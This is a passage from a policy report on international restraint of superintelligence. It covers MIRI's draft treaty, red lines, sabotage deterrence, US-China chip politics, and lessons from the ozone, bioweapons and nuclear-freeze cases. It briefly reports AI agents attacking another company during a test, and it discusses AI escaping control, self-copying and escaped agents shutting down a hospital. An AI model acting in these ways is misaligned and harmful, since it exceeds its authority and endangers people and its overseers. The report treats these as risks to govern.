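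Better algorithms would gradually weaken both the limits on computation and the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. For a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train, the table shows what would happen if this trend continued. The last column assumes 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a declared site, running at full speed.

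| Years from now | Operations needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the model would need fewer than 10²² operations, and a developer could lawfully train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The falling need for computation is the best argument for restricting research, because without a restriction inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

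The treaty's director-general could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting cut to a limit that had become too loose. A limit that fell automatically every year, unless both governments voted to keep it, would be safer.

### Cheating, distrust and power

A country could break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and training on chips it had lawfully declared. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, perhaps before other countries had agreed on sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips because a milder treaty is more likely to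 be accepted and would preserve the benefits of today's AI. They trust that good inspections and a firm willingness to respond would be enough, which is the part of their case most open to doubt.

China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Under the draft, each could run its own checks and send its own inspectors, so neither would have to rely on the technical body's findings. However, those inspectors would see valuable code and learn where every large cluster is, which would be useful to thieves and military planners. A ban on removing data or storage devices would limit theft, but inspectors could still remember ideas they had seen. The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve inspections at short notice and to act by consensus, so the rules would have to state that a suspected member could not veto an inspection of its own sites. Even with good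 inspections, a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a reason to cheat.

The enforcing body could also become dangerous. Two governments would decide which countries could use large numbers of AI chips and which research was legal, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it. If it is far away, the world would have accepted the surveillance long before it needed to. Fixed review dates and seats for other countries would reduce the danger from the enforcing body, though more members might slow decisions.

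The last major drawback is the loss of what AI would have achieved. Like the Sanders–Casar ban, a long halt could result in deaths that a more capable AI would have prevented. Existing models would remain available, and the exception for medical technology could preserve some of the benefits, but researchers cannot always predict which general advances will lead to a cure.

### Red lines and threats of sabotage

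The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a narrower proposal, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Suggested prohibitions include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without permission. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call when its organisers presented it at the United Nations in September 2025.

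Governments could accept some of these red lines without slowing AI development, because few of them want an AI to launch missiles. Such lines would be easier to agree on than MIRI's treaty, but developers could continue towards superintelligence until they crossed one, and they may not notice in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, though OpenAI had not decided to attack it. A red line against AI escaping its developer's control would therefore need a safety margin, such as a limit on training or a test at an earlier stage. The negotiations would then resemble those over MIRI's treaty.

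*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that the great powers already deter one another, without a treaty, from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that saw a rival getting close could spy on the project, sabotage it with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres, so each state expects any attempt to fail. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It recommends making the threat of sabotage clearer and keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists.

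This plan needs no signatures or inspectors, but a state has to know when to strike. Let p be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival's project will succeed, D the harm it would suffer if the project did, and W the harm it would suffer in a conflict over sabotage. Striking makes sense only if

p × D > W

With invented values of 100 for D and 20 for W, the state would wait until it thought the chance was above 20%. The threat would therefore deter least early in a project, when sabotage would be easiest, and most near the end, when there might be little time left. A rival could hide its progress to keep p low, and a mistaken estimate could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Regular inspections would reduce both dangers, so deterrence would work better with some of the verification that a treaty needs.

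Wang wants AI researchers to change course, although he is now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the AI race. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, he wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

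The United States could offer China access to advanced chips in return for inspections. MIRI's draft uses the same incentive, since only members could operate large clusters. Such an offer would be worth less if China could make its own chips or obtain American ones without giving anything up.

China is trying to make its own chips. The best American chip that its companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had ordered few of them while building up their own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the offer will keep its value for some time. But every Chinese factory that replaces an American supplier makes chips that foreign inspectors would find harder to count, so export controls that slow a rival down now can also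 make a later treaty harder to verify.

US chip restrictions also damage trust. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and that two Chinese ministries objected. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that China threatened countermeasures, and that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. If he trades those sales for tariff cuts or soybean purchases, he can no longer offer them in exchange for AI inspections.

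China also has means of pressure. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The ban was widely seen as retaliation for American chip controls. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but its other export controls remain in place.

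American control over chips also depends on allies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026), the Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill to tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. El Balad also reports him saying that Dutch export controls are for his country to decide. The United States could therefore struggle to tighten or relax controls as part of a deal with China unless the Netherlands agreed.

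### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump calls AI "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The dialogue, which the US calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is therefore about AI in general, and neither government has agreed to limit superintelligence in this report's sense.

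The US administration described the November talks as the first, but China's commerce ministry said that the countries had already held one during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) says that both sides then confirmed the next meeting for 27 November. A search of news coverage up to 4 December found no report that it had taken place or been cancelled.

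Using the trade talks for the AI dialogue gives officials a regular time to meet, but also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. VOA reported that two days before the meeting was due, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The trade truce expires on 10 January.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither government is likely to accept limits unless both recognise the same dangers. The talks could help them do so, but do not oblige either one to slow down.

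The incident channel could prevent a war if, for instance, American AI agents escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, and China mistook it for an attack. But a government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Congress has not passed a federal reporting law. A week and a half before the planned talks, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

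In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but that people had to watch it carefully. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

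Trump's opposition rules out MIRI's treaty for now, but Xi's words do not show that China would sign it, since a government can favour human control of AI and still refuse inspectors. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. China's foreign ministry repeated in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A two-country council that denied chips to outsiders would give China much more power than a UN body would, but it would contradict the principles China has presented to developing countries.

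The United Nations has so far provided expertise and a place to talk. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could still help where inspectors cannot, because American and Chinese leaders might believe a warning from scientists of many countries when they would not believe one from each other.

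Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reported. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to keep going, and the United States fears losing its lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. A rule requiring companies in both countries to report escaped agents would be a modest result, but it would produce reports to send through the incident channel.

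## Past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies

Past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies have had very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 nearly eliminated emissions of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to make them. Most Americans came to support the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. The governments involved had very different things to gain or lose, which helps show what an agreement on AI would need.

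### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) reports that American consumers responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, long before any treaty.

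Governments took longer. The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted to wait for more evidence, and Britain worried about its chemical company ICI. American industry began to accept controls in 1986, apparently because it was making good progress on substitutes. Ronald Reagan's administration was divided until his economic advisers found that controls would cost much less, and achieve much more, than officials had expected. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein gives its estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

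| | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had joined. The estimates are uncertain because they put a money value on illnesses and deaths as far ahead as 2165, including more than five million deaths from skin cancer. But even if the benefits of acting alone had been only a tenth as large, they would have been more than six times the cost. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and unlike most countries' decisions about a shared danger, its decision did not have to depend on what others did.

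In Montreal, American negotiators asked for a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans offered a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them, initially worth $240 million. The member countries then tightened the limits several times. By 2008, according to Sunstein, global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

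A small country still had a reason to free-ride, since it could enjoy a healthier ozone layer without giving up CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that the treaty's members dealt with this by threatening to stop trading CFCs, and products that contained them, with any country that stayed out. He points out that this kind of threat makes joining more attractive as more countries join.

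A simple formula illustrates the argument. Suppose that joining costs a country c, that its own cuts bring it a benefit b, and that it receives a payment p from richer members. If it stays out, it loses trade worth t with each of the n members. Joining pays if

n > (c − b − p) / t

If c is 10, b is 2 and t is 0.1, all invented values, a country that receives no payment should join once there are more than 80 members. A payment of 5 lowers that number to 30. The payments also made the threat fairer to poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem.

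The threat of a trade ban had to be believable, but such bans usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry out this threat, because CFC production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia suggested that it might not comply, other members hinted at restricting trade, and that was enough to persuade it to comply.

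Barrett adds in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol therefore gave them a new market when it closed the old one. He calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable".

They were so favourable that some economists think the treaty only committed countries to what they would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperation and by its absence, and concluded that the treaty did make a difference. The EPA's figures suggest that the United States might have acted without the treaty, but they do not explain why poorer countries joined.

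### The Biological Weapons Convention

In July 1969 Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme on 25 November. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, when it began to negotiate the final text with the United States. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) on the history of the Soviet programme show that the two governments removed a ban on research and verification provisions from the British draft.

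The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons, but it had been developing them since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the Soviet Union decided to expand this work at about the time Nixon stopped the American program.

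Four Soviet scientists wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1971 to recommend genetic engineering as a source of new weapons. They mainly wanted money for research in molecular genetics, according to the University of Maryland. The programme that followed set out to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to several antibiotics and to combine dangerous viruses. It eventually involved five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them operating under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical research, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. At one institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons.

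American intelligence may have made matters worse. Until mid-1971 it fed the Soviets false information, including, after Nixon's announcement, the claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, but none of the available Politburo documents mentions the deception, so its effect is unclear.

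In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government covered up the cause. American protests over the following years achieved little. In November 1986 the Politburo began to plan the destruction of its stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, because negotiations over a separate treaty on chemical weapons had made foreign inspections likely. Advanced research continued, but the prospect of inspections had done more to curb the program than 14 years of an uninspected ban on biological weapons.

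Outsiders got good evidence only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to the West. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government in May 1990, 18 years after the signing, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything. His successor Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in April 1992, and Russia admitted the violation that September. Foreign experts visited some sites, but the visits ended after Russia insisted on detailed rules and on access to American laboratories abroad. An attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

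The convention did not cause American disarmament, which Nixon had ordered before the treaty existed. Its clearest achievement is that no state now claims to have or want biological weapons, or defends using them, as the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes. It also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting the Soviet Union over its violations. Iraq broke the ban too, and although the convention may have discouraged less determined countries from starting programmes, nobody can know how many.

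Violating a ban on superintelligence would be more dangerous than violating the ban on biological weapons. Biological weapons do most of their harm if someone decides to use them, and the Soviet Union apparently never used its own on a large scale. A superintelligence could escape the control of a government that only meant to keep it in reserve, so a single violator might cause a catastrophe.

### The nuclear freeze

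Of the three cases, the freeze campaign is the closest to today's AI politics, and the campaign group Irreplaceable has copied it. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, suggested that peace groups unite behind a single demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Wittner estimates that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982, while the Arms Control Association's book review *Freeze!* puts the crowd at about 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes. In five polls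 in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as a year earlier.

Congress was harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with one supporting the ongoing arms-reduction talks with the Soviet Union, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982). The substitute let members vote for fewer weapons without voting for a freeze. Similarly, in polls on AI, a ban loses much of its support when people can choose guardrails instead.

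After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. The debate had taken 42 hours, but MacKay (1983), in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, thought the result purely symbolic. The resolution did not bind the president, and it let the United States keep modernising and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement (Voteview). Reagan rejected even this version, calling it "internally inconsistent" (Reagan Library, 1983). On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment (Voteview).

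Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won re-election. News coverage of the freeze movement had already fallen sharply, and the movement faded. Yet in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to this. Wittner thinks it mattered a great deal. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Gorbachev met Western activists and acted on some of their advice. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*,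 also credits opponents of nuclear weapons, inside and outside government, with shifting the superpowers' aim from limiting arsenals to reducing them.

*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) argues that the White House treated the nuclear freeze as an electoral problem and never seriously considered adopting it. Advisers hoped to use abortion to divide the freeze's Catholic supporters from its secular leaders, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents were helping the movement. The arms build-up continued. Reagan had already favoured abolishing nuclear weapons in 1945, when he was an actor, so he did not get the idea from the movement.

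In a review of Freeman's book, Griffith (2025) objects that the INF Treaty came from a policy the movement opposed. Reagan had offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. When the Soviet Union refused, he deployed hundreds of the American missiles and later traded them away. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given him nothing to trade. But this account makes the strategy look more deliberate than it was. According to Peterson, the official who pushed hardest for the offer expected Moscow to reject it, so the eventual success depended heavily on Gorbachev.

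There is fairly good evidence that public pressure changed what Reagan said, and his remark to his secretary of state suggests that it also made him keener to negotiate. There is much less reason to think it determined the terms of a treaty signed years after the movement peaked. A historian at a Wilson Center event similarly described the movement as one of several important influences on nuclear policy. Campaigners against superintelligence could reasonably hope for the same kind of influence, but it would help them only if a willing negotiating partner appeared in time.

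### The same four questions

The table compares the three cases with an international halt to superintelligence.

| Case | Who had to act | What they gained or lost | Whose action they depended on | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Governments of countries that made or used CFCs | Large health benefits at low cost; producers could sell substitutes | Others' cuts nearly tripled the American benefit, but acting alone still paid | 13 years from warning to treaty |
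| Biological weapons | The American and Soviet governments | The US gave up weapons it had already renounced; the Soviet Union hoped for a secret advantage | Each relied on the other's honesty | Under 3 years from British draft to signing; 20 more until Russia admitted cheating |
| Nuclear freeze | The president, the Senate and the Soviet leadership | Less danger of war; Reagan would have lost his build-up and bargaining chips | Each superpower relied on the other | No freeze; 8 years from Forsberg's proposal to the INF Treaty |
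| Advanced AI | The American and Chinese governments, and a few companies | Less risk of catastrophe; lost revenue, medical advances and perhaps military power | Each country relies on the other, and both on developers elsewhere | Unknown; about half of Americans in 2025 expected superhuman AI within five years |

The biggest difference from the ozone case is that one country can achieve much less on AI by acting alone. By the EPA's figures, the United States could get 38% of the ozone treaty's benefits alone. If the nearest Chinese AI company could catch up in about six months, as MIRI's draft treaty guesses, an American pause would cause only a short delay. In this respect AI is closer to the nuclear freeze, although opponents of the freeze could at least count on both sides surviving if deterrence held.

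### How far the cases apply to AI

AI is also worth far more money than any of these technologies. The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion, or a little over $60 billion in today's money. Four technology companies planned to invest more than ten times that amount in 2026 alone. A valuable technology can still be restrained if companies can profit from a safer substitute, as the makers of CFCs did. Specialised medical or scientific AI might be such a substitute, but not for customers who want a machine that can do any job.

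CFCs did their damage gradually, so governments could begin with a 50% cut and tighten it as substitutes improved. But halving the number of companies building superintelligence would not halve the danger if one company was enough to cause a catastrophe. And if superintelligence is only a few years away, governments cannot take 13 years to agree, as they did with CFCs.

Private companies develop AI, which could make restraint harder or easier. Companies can lobby against a law or move abroad, whereas Nixon could end the US biological weapons programme by announcing that it was over. But a government that wants to stop a company can send inspectors, and the company's employees can talk to journalists. Soviet biological weapons scientists, by contrast, worked under secret police supervision for the same state that had signed the treaty banning those weapons.

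A finished AI model is also much easier to hide than a weapons factory, because a copy can fit on a portable drive. Training one at today's frontier scale still takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find, but the size of a facility doesn't show what it is used for. Soviet bioweapons factories had 20,000-litre fermenters, and both a factory of that kind and a large data centre could have a legitimate civilian purpose.

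The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members may work better for AI. MIRI's draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join, and its members would have a selfish reason to enforce this, since they would fear AI development moving to those countries. But Barrett warns that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then requires penalties too severe to be credible. A modest loss of trade would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it the strongest power on earth.

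Despite these differences, people have left some valuable technologies alone. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) set out to collect cases in which people could have gained substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Possible examples include large-scale geoengineering and genetic changes to human embryos intended for birth, which most countries have avoided despite some obvious uses.

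The project's strict definition excludes much of the evidence people usually cite. The United States gained from giving up CFCs, so it was hardly resisting a temptation. Superintelligence does not fit the definition neatly either, because its developers could also die in the catastrophe. It fits if they do not believe in the danger, a possibility the project explicitly includes. Restraint would then have to come from people who believe in the danger and have some power over the developers.

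A long list of resisted technologies would show that restraint is possible but not how often it works, because famous cases are not a random sample. If people tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with ten, but historians wrote about eight of the successes and eight of the failures, readers would think that restraint worked half the time rather than a tenth of the time. The list would also omit any technology that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it. But historians can undercount successes too, because researchers who quietly drop a dangerous idea may leave no treaty, protest or scandal to find.

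A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that experts in some past year considered both valuable and dangerous, chosen without regard to what happened later. Researchers would then check how many had been built 20 years on, and who had tried to stop each one. The result would still be only a rough guide to superintelligence, since few of the technologies would have attracted as much investment.
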